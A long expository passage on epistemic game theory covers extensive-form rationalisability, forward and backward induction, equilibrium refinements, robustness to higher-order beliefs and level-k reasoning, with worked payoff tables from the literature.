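Unlike ordinary certainty, strong belief in a claim doesn't guarantee strong belief in the weaker claims it implies, and this causes much of the trouble in this area. If Bob is certain that Ann will choose Out, he is also certain that she will either choose Out or go In and play B. But suppose Bob begins certain of Out and, if Ann goes In, expects her to play S. He strongly believes that she will choose Out, because he only has to believe this until she refutes it by going In. He does not strongly believe the weaker claim, because it is still possible after she goes In and he no longer believes it.

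Strong belief is not monotone, so Battigalli's version requires players to respect every hypothesis on the list. If Bob had to respect only the strongest hypothesis, he could ignore all the others once a move refuted it.

In a game with three or more players, suppose Carol makes a move that no rational player would make. Bob may then drop his belief in every other player's rationality, or only in Carol's. Catonini (2017), in *Rationalizability and Epistemic Priority Orderings*, prefers the second rule, under which Bob judges each opponent by that opponent's own moves. The procedure predicts the same outcomes under either rule, because the rules differ only at points in the game that some player's surviving strategies already rule out.

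### The same play by a different route

Battigalli proved that, in any game with perfect information and no relevant ties, every profile of extensive-form rationalisable strategies leads to the same play as the subgame-perfect equilibrium. Forward and backward induction therefore give the same path of play in these games, even though only forward induction takes past moves into account.

In Ben-Porath's centipede game, the two procedures even remove the same plans in the same order. In other games, they give the same play but differ on what would happen at points that play does not reach. The following payoffs fit Battigalli's example of this, in which Ann and Bob again take turns to stop or continue.

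| How the game ends | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann stops at once** | 3 | 0 |
| **Bob stops at his first move** | 2 | 2 |
| **Ann stops at her second move** | 1 | 1 |
| **Bob stops at his second move** | 0 | 4 |
| **Nobody stops** | 4 | 3 |

By backward induction, every player would stop at every move. Bob would stop at the last move, so Ann would stop just before that, so Bob would stop at his first move, and so Ann would stop at hers.

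Extensive-form rationalisability first removes two plans. It removes Bob's plan to continue twice, because stopping at the end gives him 4 rather than 3. It also removes Ann's plan to continue and then stop, because that gives her at most 2, while stopping at once gives her 3. Her plan to continue twice survives, because it would give her 4 if Bob never stopped. So if Ann continues, Bob must expect her to continue again, and he continues too, expecting to get 4 by stopping at the end. Ann expects him to do this, which would leave her with 0, so she stops at once.

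So Ann stops immediately under either theory, and an observer would see no difference. But if she had continued, a subgame-perfect Bob would have stopped at his first move, while a forward-reasoning Bob would have continued.

The theorem is surprising. Battigalli's original proof relies on advanced results about the stability of equilibria, and he said he knew of no more intuitive one. He also conceded that reading past moves as rational still leaves some of the least believable predictions of standard equilibrium theory, such as the complete absence of cooperation when people play the Prisoner's Dilemma a fixed number of times.

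The connection fails when a game has relevant ties. In Battigalli's example, player 1 goes left or right, and player 2 sees the move and is indifferent between two replies to each move. The procedure removes no strategies. Player 1 may therefore go right for fear of a bad reply to left, even though player 2 would have given a good one. No equilibrium allows that combination. A tie can also change the play, as in the investment game, where Ann can still hire Bob and end up with nothing.

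### Opposite replies to the same surprise

Perea uses a small game to contrast the two ways of reasoning. Ann can choose b, which ends the game with 3 for her and 0 for Bob, or a, after which she and Bob choose simultaneously. These payoffs fit the description.

| | Bob: e | Bob: f | Bob: g |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: a, then c** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: a, then d** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 4, 0 |

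Bob has no reason to play g, since both e and f are better for him whatever Ann does. Ann can get more than 3 only if he plays g, so she chooses b. What should Bob do if she chooses a instead?

If Bob reasons backward, he takes her move as given and assumes that she still believes he is rational. She then expects him to play e or f, and against either one c gives her 2 and d gives her 1. She will play c, so he plays e.

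If he reasons forward, he looks for a plan that would justify the other player's giving up 3. The only such plan is to play d in the hope that he plays g. So he expects d and plays f.

The case for f is that Ann turned down a sure 3. If she did so on purpose, she must be planning to play d, because c could never have made up for the 3. To play e, Bob has to suppose that she turned down the 3 by accident and that the accident reveals nothing about her plans.

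The case for e is that if Ann chose a deliberately, she must think Bob is likely to be irrational. For a followed by d to be her best response, she must give g a probability of at least 2/3, although g is his worst move in every case. Forward reasoning lets Bob keep his belief that Ann is rational, but he has to give up his belief that she thinks he is rational. It is not obvious that he should keep the first belief rather than the second. Bob should play f if he thinks d is more likely than c, which depends on whether Ann is more likely to expect him to be irrational than to have chosen a by mistake.

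The outside-option game is a better case for forward induction. Ann needs only to expect Bob to play B, which is a rational choice, so Bob can explain her move without supposing that either player doubts the other's rationality.

Neither theory always restricts strategies more than the other. If b gave Ann 5 instead of 3, no plan could justify a. A forward-reasoning Bob would then have no rational explanation for a and could play e or f, while a backward-reasoning Bob would still play e. In the outside-option game, forward reasoning is more restrictive. Perea conjectured that backward reasoning always allows every outcome that forward reasoning allows, but could not find a general proof.

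The order of elimination also affects the two procedures differently. Suppose the forward procedure removes only g in the first round of Perea's game, leaving "a, then c" in place. After a, c then strictly dominates d. Removing d next makes e better than f, and the procedure ends with e, the backward answer. To get f, one has to remove everything possible in each round.

This is because the rounds of elimination also rank strategies from least to most rational. Bob uses this ranking to interpret unexpected moves, so the players must agree on it. Backward rationalisability does not use a fixed ranking, so Bob can expect S after In even though the procedure has eliminated Ann's plan to go In and play S.

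An earlier example of Perea's shows one clear advantage of a fixed ranking. The backward prediction depended on whether the tree represented a hidden move as simultaneous or as already made. The forward prediction is the same in both trees, because a strictly dominated choice is equally irrational whenever the player makes it.

### When everyone knows the custom

So far, Bob has been free to explain Ann's move by any belief she might have held. In real situations, customs rule out some beliefs. *Context-Dependent Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Friedenberg, 2009) gives the example of a country where everybody drives on the right and everybody knows it. If Ann sees Bob coming towards her on the left, she can't explain this by supposing that he expects her to be on the left too.

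They apply the idea to the outside-option game, using the convention that a lady who gets to move will play for her own best outcome. In their version the woman replies, but here Bob does, so the convention would be that Bob always plays for his favourite outcome, S. Everyone believes that Ann expects S, whatever happens in the game.

A rational Ann then chooses Out. If she goes In anyway, Bob can no longer suppose she is hoping for B, because he is sure she expects S. He has to conclude that she is irrational, and he may then expect her to play S, in which case he should play S himself. Out is therefore consistent with rationality and common strong belief in rationality, although the unrestricted procedure eliminates it. Adding an assumption about beliefs has made Out possible, which could not happen if strong belief were monotone.

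Battigalli and Friedenberg also describe what can happen across all such contexts. Take a set of strategies for each player. Some context leads to exactly these sets if, for every strategy in a player's set, there is a system of conjectures such that

1. the strategy is a sequential best response to it;
2. it strongly believes that the other player's strategy comes from the other set;
3. every other sequential best response to it is in the player's own set as well.

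The outside-option game has three such pairs of sets.

| Ann's strategies | Bob's strategies |
|---|---|
| **In, then B** | B |
| **Out** | S |
| **Out** | B or S |

The first results when no context restricts the players' beliefs, and the third results from the convention. Bob can break the convention, because it restricts what Ann expects of him, not what he does. In *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012) show that an existing method, directed rationalisability, gives equivalent sets by running the elimination with some conjectures forbidden from the start.

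A convention can even make the theorem about backward induction play fail. Suppose Ann can stop, which gives both players 2, or pass to Bob. Bob can stop, which gives both 1, or pass back to Ann, who then chooses between 3 each and nothing for either. Without a convention, both pass and get 3. But if by convention everyone is sure that Ann expects Bob to stop, she stops at once, and both get only 2 even though both are rational. If she passed, Bob would have to think her irrational, and he might stop for fear that she would choose nothing for either.

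The context has a limited effect on the outcome. Battigalli and Friedenberg find that play follows the backward induction path in every context, both in a short centipede game and in a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a fixed number of times. In games with perfect information and no relevant ties, the payoffs are always those of some pure-strategy Nash equilibrium.

### A custom or just an announcement?

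Whether Bob should keep such a belief after a surprise depends on where it came from. Catonini shows this with a game in which Ann can bribe Bob, a public official.

| Play | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **No bribe** | 0 | 0 |
| **Bribe, and Bob reports it** | −2 | 0 |
| **Bribe, Bob accepts, and Ann goes ahead** | 1 | 1 |
| **Bribe, Bob accepts, and Ann confesses** | −1 | −3 |

Suppose Bob believes that Ann is rational and that she expects him to report her. If she then offers a bribe, he has to drop one of these beliefs.

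If officials in that country are known to be incorruptible, he may keep his belief about what she expected and conclude that she is irrational. She might then confess, and he should report her if he thinks the chance of that is above one quarter. Ann can foresee this and offer no bribe. But if Bob has merely announced that he would report any bribe, a more natural explanation is that she didn't take him seriously. He then expects her to go ahead, so he accepts, and Ann should offer the bribe.

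The payoffs are the same in both cases. Directed rationalisability describes the first, in which players keep their belief in the custom even when they give up their belief in rationality. For the second, Catonini proposes selective rationalisability, which runs the ordinary procedure to the end and then applies the restrictions on beliefs to the strategies that are left. It therefore never allows a strategy that extensive-form rationalisability excludes. If the restrictions conflict with what remains, as Bob's announcement does here, it returns no strategies, so nobody who reasons this way could believe the announcement.

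Catonini finds games in which the two methods' predictions do not overlap, so giving priority to rationality does not always narrow the prediction. The methods agree on the outcome when the players' shared expectation is only that the game will follow a particular path.

Catonini argues that selective rationalisability suits agreements that nobody can enforce, since a player who breaks one probably never believed in it. That seems right for promises made just before a game, but less so for a rule like driving on the right, because it is much easier to believe that a driver who breaks the rule is drunk than that he has never heard of it.

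### Cautious players

Extensive-form rationalisability permits some careless choices because it lets players be completely certain of what others will do. In a simultaneous game it is the same as ordinary rationalisability, so it allows some weakly dominated choices, such as choosing to split in *Golden Balls* when a player cares only about their own winnings.

Prudent rationalisability, which Aviad Heifetz and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a version of rationalisability for cautious players. They defined it by eliminating strategies and left open whether it could also be defined by restricting beliefs, as Battigalli had done for Pearce's procedure. De Vito (2025) shows that it can in *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle*.

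De Vito's players never rule anything out, but they may give some strategies an infinitesimal probability, which is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. A player cautiously believes a claim if she considers each strategy that fits it infinitely more likely than all the strategies that don't fit it combined. She c-strongly believes the claim if she cautiously believes it from the start until the moves refute it. The procedure keeps the strategies that are best responses when players c-strongly believe every earlier hypothesis on the list.

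In the outside-option game, let ε be an infinitesimal. Once the first round has removed Ann's plan to go In and play S, Bob might hold these beliefs:

| | Out | In, then B | In, then S |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before Ann moves** | 1 − ε − ε² | ε | ε² |
| **After In** | 0 | 1/(1 + ε) | ε/(1 + ε) |

He was almost certain that Ann would choose Out, but he gave In a positive probability, so he can update by Bayes' rule when she chooses In. He then becomes almost certain that she will play B. He therefore plays B, and the procedure gives the same result as Pearce's.

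De Vito proves that this procedure leaves the same strategies, round by round, as removing every weakly dominated strategy of every player in each round. The result partly resolves the conflict in that method between allowing for every strategy and ruling some out. With infinitesimals, Ann can regard the strategies already removed as infinitely unlikely and still allow for them. The result also lets one find the prudent strategies from the payoff table alone, even though their definition refers to what players learn during the game.

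Assuming that others are cautious can conflict with assuming that they reason many steps ahead. A surprising move may fit two explanations: the player reasons many steps ahead but is careless, or she is careful but reasons less far. On De Vito's reading of prudent rationalisability, a prudent reasoner always chooses the second explanation. An extensive-form reasoner would choose the first, so the two reasoners could expect different behaviour from her in the rest of the game. It is not obvious why people who are careful should be so sure that everyone else is too.

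## What equilibrium adds in sequential games

Every version of rationalisability lets players be wrong about one another. In a Nash equilibrium each player is right about the others' strategies, so any two players have the same expectation about what a third will do. Equilibrium theories for sequential games often also require players to agree about what would happen after moves that nobody makes.

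### What players must know

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger worked out what players need to know for equilibrium to follow. In the simplest case, each player is rational and knows her own payoffs and the strategies the others have chosen. Their strategies then form a Nash equilibrium, because each is a best response to the others' actual strategies. This result doesn't require any player to know that another is rational.

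People who choose at the same time rarely know each other's choices, so the main results concern their conjectures about those choices. In the two-player result, if both players know the payoffs and each other's rationality and conjectures, then the two conjectures, read as mixed strategies, are best responses to each other. To see why, suppose Bob thinks Ann might play s. He knows her conjecture and that she is rational, so s must be a best response to that conjecture. The same is true of every strategy that Ann thinks Bob might play.

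With three players, these conditions are too weak. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, two players (here Ann and Bob) play matching pennies. Carol can take 2 or bet that their coins will match, which pays 3 if they do and 0 if they don't. Ann and Bob each think the other is equally likely to show heads or tails. Carol agrees about each coin separately but thinks there is a 3/4 chance that they match, so the bet is worth 2.25 to her and she takes it. All of this is common knowledge, and everyone is rational. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because in equilibrium the coins would be independent and the bet would be worth only 1.5.

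The players in this example lack a common prior. Players have a common prior if their probabilities differ only because they have received different information. Ann thinks heads and tails are equally likely for Bob whichever side she shows herself. If she and Carol had started from the same probabilities, Carol would have to treat the coins as independent too. Aumann and Brandenburger prove that, with three or more players, conjectures form an equilibrium if the players have a common prior, everyone knows the payoffs and that everyone is rational, and the conjectures are common knowledge. Further examples show that none of these conditions can be dropped.

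Common belief in rationality covers only part of this list. Under it, Ann may still not know what Bob expects of her, and the players may start from different probabilities. Aumann and Brandenburger describe one way to learn another person's conjecture, though they don't want to make too much of the example. A woman buying a car may know the statistics on customers' bargaining that the salesman relies on, and so know what he expects of her. Players can also reach an equilibrium by accident, without knowing any of these things.

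Halpern and Moses (2018), in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality*, review earlier results that show what a common prior adds. Common knowledge of rationality alone gives rationalisability with correlated conjectures. If the players also share a prior, that prior describes a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator could privately recommend a strategy to each player and nobody would gain by disobeying. If the shared prior also makes the players' strategies independent, it describes a Nash equilibrium.

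### Agreeing about what never happens

In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, as *Sequential Games* puts it, each player's strategy is sequentially optimal given correct conjectures about the others' strategies. When players cannot see all the earlier moves, they also need beliefs about what has already happened. David Kreps and Robert Wilson added these in 1982 with sequential equilibrium, which Milchtaich (2023), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, defines in terms of an assessment (μ, x). Here x is a strategy profile, in which players may randomise, and μ gives the probability of each history that could have led to each information set. An assessment is a sequential equilibrium if

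1. at every information set, the player's strategy in x is best from there on, given μ and the others' strategies in x;
2. (μ, x) is the limit of a sequence of assessments (μᵏ, xᵏ) in which xᵏ gives every move a positive probability and μᵏ follows from xᵏ by Bayes' rule.

A sequential best response requires only that a player have some updating system of their own, whereas sequential equilibrium requires all players to share a single assessment. They all expect the strategy profile x, continue to expect it for the rest of the game after someone departs from it, and explain the departure by the same pattern of small mistakes.

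The second condition can be very restrictive. *Rational play in games* (Bonanno, 2021) gives an example in which two players are each supposed to choose a, and a third moves only if at least one of them has chosen b, without seeing who did. If the first two each choose b by mistake with probability 0.01, independently of each other, the probability that both did so, given that at least one did, is 0.0001/0.0199, or about 0.005. This probability approaches zero as mistakes become rarer, so the third player must be certain that only one of them departed from the plan. Bonanno sees no compelling reason for this. The third player could reasonably suspect that something she has not observed led both of them to choose b, just as Carol could expect Ann and Bob to make matching choices because they read the same newspaper.

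Elsewhere the condition does not restrict beliefs. Milchtaich gives a game in which Ann can stay out or choose L or R. If she chooses L or R, Bob replies with l or r without seeing which she chose. The payoffs below follow that game, with Ann's payoff from staying out set at 1.

| | Bob: l | Bob: r |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Out** | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| **Ann: L** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: R** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |

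In one sequential equilibrium, Ann stays out because, if she came in, Bob would think she had chosen R and play r. But L and R always give Ann the same payoff, so Bob could just as well think she had chosen L. He would then play l, and Ann should come in. Milchtaich objects that theorists choose such beliefs much as they choose strategies, but without having to justify them. The beliefs can't be a convention either, since Bob never moves in equilibrium. Milchtaich instead accepts an equilibrium only if it works under every consistent belief. Such an equilibrium does not always exist. If staying out gave Ann more than 2, it would be her only sensible choice, but no single reply by Bob would be best under every belief. In that case, Milchtaich predicts that Ann stays out and leaves Bob's reply unspecified, which is close to how rationalisability handles it.

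### Beliefs that experience never corrects

Equilibrium is easier to defend when people play the same game many times and learn what others do. But they see only the moves that players actually make. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine therefore proposed self-confirming equilibrium in 1993. In it, each player's strategy is a best response to her beliefs, and her beliefs are correct about the play that results. Her beliefs may still be wrong about what others would do at points that play never reaches.

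Bonanno explains the difference from Nash equilibrium with one of Fudenberg and Levine's games. Ann chooses a or d. If she chooses a, Bob chooses either A, which ends the game, or D. After d or D, Carol chooses L or R without knowing which of the two was played.

| Play | Ann | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a, A** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **d, L** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **d, R** | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **a, D, L** | 0 | 3 | 1 |
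| **a, D, R** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose Ann plays a because she thinks Carol would answer d with L, and Bob plays A because he thinks Carol would answer D with R. Carol can't tell d from D, so she would make the same choice after either, and one of the other two is wrong about her. But Carol never moves, so neither Ann nor Bob finds out.

No Nash equilibrium leads to this play. If Ann and Bob agreed that Carol would choose R with probability r, Ann would expect 3r from d, so she would play a only if r were at most 1/3. Bob would expect 3(1 − r) from D, so he would play A only if r were at least 2/3.

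The play is nevertheless rationalisable, even in the extensive-form sense. Carol can justify R if she thinks Ann departed from the play, and L if she thinks Bob did. Ann can therefore expect L while Bob expects R. Carol gains from their disagreement, because a followed by A gives her 2, more than any other outcome. Bonanno credits Joseph Greenberg with the observation that Carol would refuse to answer if asked what she would do.

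This kind of disagreement needs a third player. With only two players who do not randomise, a self-confirming play is always the play of some Nash equilibrium. In that equilibrium, Ann follows the strategy Bob expects of her, and Bob follows the strategy Ann expects of him. The play stays the same because both were already right about it. Neither can gain by deviating, because each now faces the strategy they expected.

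Ann could find out by trying d once, although she expects this to lower her payoff by 1. According to *Rationalizable partition-confirmed equilibrium* (2015), wrong beliefs matter more when players are impatient and have little incentive to experiment. Very patient players experiment enough to rule out non-Nash outcomes, but not necessarily enough to justify backward induction.

A self-confirming belief need not make sense from the other player's point of view. Rubinstein and Wolinsky, in *Rationalizable Conjectural Equilibrium*, therefore assume common knowledge that everyone does the best they can given what they know, including a signal about the others' actions. If the signal reveals those actions completely, the result is a Nash equilibrium. If it reveals nothing, every profile of rationalisable strategies remains possible.

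Bernheim's four-strategy game illustrates what the extra assumption does. Nine profiles are rationalisable, since Ann can play a1, a2 or a3 and Bob can play b1, b2 or b3. Suppose each player learns only their own payoff, and consider (a1, b3), which gives Ann 7 and Bob 0. Ann can infer from her 7 that Bob is playing b3, and a1 is her best response. Bob can infer from his 0 that Ann is playing a1 or a4. If he is certain that it is a4, he can do no better than b3, so he has no reason to change. But a4 makes sense for Ann only if she thinks Bob might play b4, which is strictly dominated. Once Bob takes her rationality into account, he concludes that she is playing a1 and switches to b1. The same reasoning rules out every other profile except the Nash equilibrium, (a2, b2).

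Esponda (2013), in *Rationalizable conjectural equilibrium*, extends this mixture of feedback and reasoning to players who are also uncertain about the structure of the game. In game trees, ruling out an empty threat, such as the monopolist's in the entry game, also requires the rival to believe that the monopolist would respond rationally to entry.

### The concepts compared

| Concept | Beliefs that must be correct | Must players agree? | Beliefs after a surprise | Prediction |
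|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium** | All those about others' strategies | Yes | No requirement | One profile per equilibrium |
| **Sequential equilibrium** | All those about others' strategies | Yes, even after surprises | Explained by small, independent mistakes | One profile, with beliefs, per equilibrium |
| **Self-confirming equilibrium** | Those about observed moves | Only about observed moves | No requirement | One profile per equilibrium |
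| **Rationalisable conjectural equilibrium** | Those the signals settle | Only where signals settle the matter | No requirement | One profile per equilibrium |
| **Initial rationalisability** | None | No | Anything that fits the moves | A set of strategies for each player |
| **Backward rationalisability** | None | No | Others are rational from now on | A set of strategies for each player |
| **Extensive-form rationalisability** | None | No | Others are as rational as their moves allow | A set of strategies for each player |

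In simultaneous games, every Nash equilibrium strategy is rationalisable, but in sequential games an equilibrium can fail extensive-form rationalisability. *Sequential Games* gives an example in which Bob can publicly burn 2 dollars before he and Ann try to coordinate. Conversely, Fudenberg and Levine's game shows that a rationalisable play need not be an equilibrium play.

| | Bob keeps the money, L | Bob keeps the money, R | Bob burns it, L | Bob burns it, R |
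|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: U** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, −1 | 0, −2 |
| **Ann: D** | 0, 0 | 1, 4 | 0, −2 | 1, 2 |

In one subgame-perfect equilibrium, Bob keeps the money and they play U and L, as they would have done if he had burned it. He gets 1, whereas burning the money would have left him with −1. Extensive-form rationalisability rules out this equilibrium as follows.

1. Bob never burns the money and then plays L. That gives him at most −1, and he gets at least 0 if he keeps the money.
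2. If he burns the money, Ann therefore expects R and plays D.
3. Bob can now count on 2 from burning the money and playing R. Keeping it and playing L gives him at most 1, so he doesn't do that.
4. If he keeps the money, Ann therefore expects R and plays D.
5. Bob keeps the money, plays R and gets 4.

Like Ann in the outside-option game, Bob benefits from an option he never uses. In the equilibrium, Ann would still expect L after seeing Bob burn money, so she would have to treat an expensive, public act as a mistake. Extensive-form rationalisability and subgame perfection always lead to the same play in games with perfect information and no relevant ties, so this conflict can't arise there.

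### Small doubts about payoffs

So far the payoffs have been common knowledge, meaning that every player knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. Equilibrium predictions can depend heavily on that assumption, as Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game of 1989 illustrates. Ann and Bob each decide whether to attack. Attacking together gives each of them 0.4, attacking alone gives −0.6, and not attacking gives 0. If these payoffs are common knowledge, both actions are rationalisable for each player, and there is one equilibrium in which both players attack and another in which neither does.

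Now suppose there is an even chance that all the payoffs from attacking are 0.8 lower, which would make attacking a mistake whatever the other player did. Only Ann learns which case holds. If the payoffs are not lowered, her computer sends Bob's a message, his computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a one-half chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange.

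If Bob hears nothing, either the payoffs are bad (probability 1/2) or they are good and the first message got lost (1/4). He therefore assigns probability 2/3 to bad payoffs and doesn't attack. If Ann sent a message and got no reply, either her message got lost (1/4) or Bob's reply did (1/8). So with probability 2/3 Bob heard nothing and won't attack. Attacking is worth at most 0.4 − 2/3 to her, or about −0.27, so she doesn't attack either. The same calculation applies at every later step. Even after a thousand messages neither player attacks, although each knows that the payoffs are good, that the other knows it, and so on through about a thousand layers.

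If the alternative payoffs had been 0.8 higher instead of lower, attacking would have been best whatever the other player did, and the same chain of reasoning would have led everyone to attack. Each action can therefore become the only rationalisable one under beliefs that are very hard to tell apart from common knowledge.

Weinstein and Yildiz proved in 2007 that this holds in general, in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*. If an action is rationalisable for a player in a finite model of the players' beliefs, we can hold any number of the lower layers of her beliefs almost fixed and choose the higher ones so that it is her only rationalisable action. The theorem assumes that every action is strictly dominant under some possible payoffs.

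The construction begins with players who are certain that their payoffs make one action dominant, so each has only one rational choice. Now suppose Ann's action is the unique best response to some conjecture about Bob. We replace each of Bob's actions in the conjecture with a version of Bob for whom that action is dominant, keeping the same probability. Ann then knows how each version will behave, so her action is the only one she can justify. Each time we repeat this step, these unusual versions of the players move to a higher level of belief.

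This is a problem for theories that select one equilibrium among several. Such a theory might predict an attack because both players do better in that equilibrium, but attacking isn't rationalisable in the model with messages and possible bad payoffs, and observing finitely many layers of belief could not rule out that model. Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that a prediction is safe from all such doubts only if it is true of every rationalisable strategy. Their later paper *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games* shows that, in infinitely repeated games, any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what they can secure for themselves are the only rationalisable payoffs under some nearby beliefs.

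Whether these doubts are small depends on how we measure them. After many messages, Ann's beliefs resemble common knowledge layer by layer. But before the exchange, she thought there was an even chance that the payoffs were different. Weinstein and Yildiz note that Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris, who count a model as close only if its initial probabilities are similar, reach a different conclusion. On their measure, a nearby model can still select not attacking, but none can select attacking. The 2007 result applies best when nobody knows how the players formed their beliefs.

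### Doubts in games played in sequence

The theorem does not carry over directly to game trees, because a strategy can't be strictly dominant if it differs from another only at a point that play may never reach. Penta (2012), in *Higher Order Uncertainty and Information*, found the right counterpart, interim sequential rationalisability, which extends initial rationalisability to players who are unsure about payoffs. If players might have sufficiently varied payoffs, its predictions are the only robust ones.

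An earlier draft, Penta (2009), *Higher Order Beliefs in Dynamic Environments*, shows how doubt can upset forward induction in a game like the outside-option game. In that game, Bob infers from Ann's going In that she will play B, because she would do better to stay out than to go In and play S. Suppose, though, that he thinks there is a 1% chance that she has unusual payoffs that make In followed by S her best plan, and that he expects an ordinary Ann to stay out with probability 0.99. After In, the probability of the unusual Ann is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01), or about one half. S is then Bob's better reply, and an ordinary Ann who foresees this should stay out. Penta builds a chain of beliefs, like the one in the e-mail game, in which this becomes the only rationalisable outcome.

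In a sequential game it also matters whether players know their own payoffs or are merely certain of them. Suppose the monopolist in the entry game is certain that a price war would leave it with nothing, but has no hard information. If entry takes it by surprise, it may revise its beliefs about the market as well as its rival, decide that a price war would pay after all, and fight. A monopolist that knew its own payoffs could not do this. Robust predictions therefore depend on what the players know in sequential games, but not in simultaneous ones.

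If the possible payoffs are rich enough, Bob can explain any move as a sensible choice by someone with unusual preferences. *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments* (2021) proves that backward, extensive-form and interim rationalisability then coincide, so the differences between the ways of interpreting a surprise disappear.

Few analysts are uncertain about everything, however. Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, holds fixed what the players know about the possible payoffs and varies only their beliefs. Forward induction is then robust to small changes in beliefs, and it can still rule out some behaviour if the possible payoffs are limited. In the outside-option game, what it rules out depends on whether Bob can exclude the possibility that Ann's payoffs would make her want to go In and play S.

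Some doubts sharpen predictions. Wang considers two players who choose simultaneously but are not sure that their choices are hidden. If it is common knowledge that Ann can't move second, and we can identify the action she would choose if Bob could see it, the strongest robust prediction is the outcome she would get by moving first. In the matching game that follows In, this prediction is that both players choose B.

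### Does rationalisability predict too little?

How much rationalisability rules out depends on the game. It leaves a wide range of behaviour possible in matching pennies and in Cournot's model with three firms, which supports the usual complaint that it rules out too little to be useful. But it gives a single answer in Cournot's model with two firms, and in the money-burning game its extensive-form version is more precise than subgame perfection.

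When equilibrium gives a more precise prediction than rationalisability, the added precision comes from information about the players, such as their shared experience. Two firms that meet once in a new market have no such experience, so the wide range of rationalisable outcomes accurately reflects how little anyone can infer from rationality alone.

Brandl and Brandt justify equilibrium in a different way, without requiring players to know that their opponents are rational. They consider rules for selecting plausible strategies in a game and its smaller versions. Deleting implausible strategies must leave the plausible ones plausible, and a single conjecture must support all of a player's plausible strategies. In almost all zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only one rule meets both conditions, and it selects exactly the strategies that players use in equilibrium.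 It does not specify how often they should use each one.

The result is weaker outside zero-sum games. In a coordination game with two pure equilibria and one mixed, three rules qualify, so the players still need a convention. In other games no rule qualifies, as in this example from Brandl and Brandt.

| | Bob: x | Bob: y | Bob: z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: 1** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Ann: 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
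| **Ann: 3** | 1, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Ann: 4** | 4, 1 | 1, 3 | 3, 0 |

Without row 4, eliminating strictly dominated strategies leaves only row 1 and x. Without row 3, it leaves only row 2 and y. If Ann has only rows 1 and 2, both x and y must therefore remain plausible for Bob. But no single conjecture makes both optimal, because he is indifferent between them only if he gives row 1 a probability of 0.4, and then each is worth 1.2 to him while z is worth 1.4.

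A defender of rationalisability would object to the demand for a single conjecture. The demand is reasonable if the list of plausible strategies describes one Ann, with one set of beliefs, who is indifferent between several options. It is much less reasonable if the list is an outsider's record of what Ann might do, because the outsider doesn't know what she believes. In Bernheim's game, a1 is sensible if Ann expects b3 and a3 is sensible if she expects b1, so the outsider has no grounds for ruling out either strategy.

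## How many steps people reason

Rationalisability requires every level of a player's beliefs to be consistent, and no real person checks that many. Bernheim therefore also considered players who check only some of them. A strategy is k-rationalisable if it has a justification whose first k levels are consistent or, equivalently, if it survives k rounds of elimination. In the earlier game of arrival times from 0 to 100, any time from 0 to 90 is 10-rationalisable.

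Bernheim proved that if strategy sets are compact and payoffs continuous, then for every distance ε > 0 there is a number K such that, whenever k > K, every k-rationalisable strategy is within ε of a rationalisable one. In Cournot's model with two firms, the only rationalisable output is 1/3, and every output left after seven rounds is within 0.01 of it. But Bernheim thought people were unlikely to reason far enough in practice for anyone to rely on this result.

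### Starting from a guess

Most experiments on the question use level-k models, which start with an assumption about how a naive person would play. A level-0 player plays that way, often choosing at random. A level-1 player chooses a best response to level 0, a level-2 player chooses a best response to level 1, and so on. In a variant called the cognitive hierarchy model, each player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels.

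A level-k strategy is always k-rationalisable, because it comes at the end of a chain of k best responses. But k-rationalisability lets the chain start anywhere, whereas a level-k model fixes the start and so usually predicts a single strategy. In Bernheim's four-strategy game, suppose level 0 chooses at random. Level-1 Ann expects 3.25 from a2 and at most 2.5 from anything else, so she plays a2, and level-1 Bob plays b2 for similar reasons. Because a2 and b2 are best responses to each other, every higher level plays this equilibrium too. If level 0 always plays a1 and b1 instead, no level reaches the equilibrium. Ann plays a3 at levels 1 and 2, a1 at levels 3 and 4, then a3 again.

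A level-k model can also predict choices that common belief in rationality rules out. In the earlier game where r gives Bob 10,000 if Ann plays her strictly dominated strategy, a level-1 Bob plays r because he thinks Ann chooses at random.

The word "level" is ambiguous. A level-2 player may be unable to reason further, or may be able to but expect everyone else to be at level 1. *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (Liu and Ziegler, 2025) distinguishes these cases by recording a player's level separately from the number of steps she reasons. It also finds that a player's level may reveal very little about what she will choose. If players of every level may hold any belief about the levels below them, including level 0, and the analyst does not know what guess they started from, then even a high-level player might choose anything that is a best response to some conjecture.

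### Actions that no guess can reach

*Robust Downward Reasoning and Rationalizability* (Liu and Ziegler, 2026) uses a stricter rule, under which every player above level 1 expects a mixture of lower levels that excludes level 0. Some games then have rationalisable actions that no player above level 1 can choose, whatever the starting guess. The smallest such game has five actions for one player and four for the other.

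| | Bob: a | Bob: b | Bob: c | Bob: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: e** | −1, 4 | −1, 0 | 2, 3 | 3, 0 |
| **Ann: f** | −1, 4 | −1, 0 | 3, 0 | 2, 3 |
| **Ann: x** | 0, 0 | 0, 4 | 4, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: y** | 0, 0 | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 3 |
| **Ann: h** | 2, 4 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

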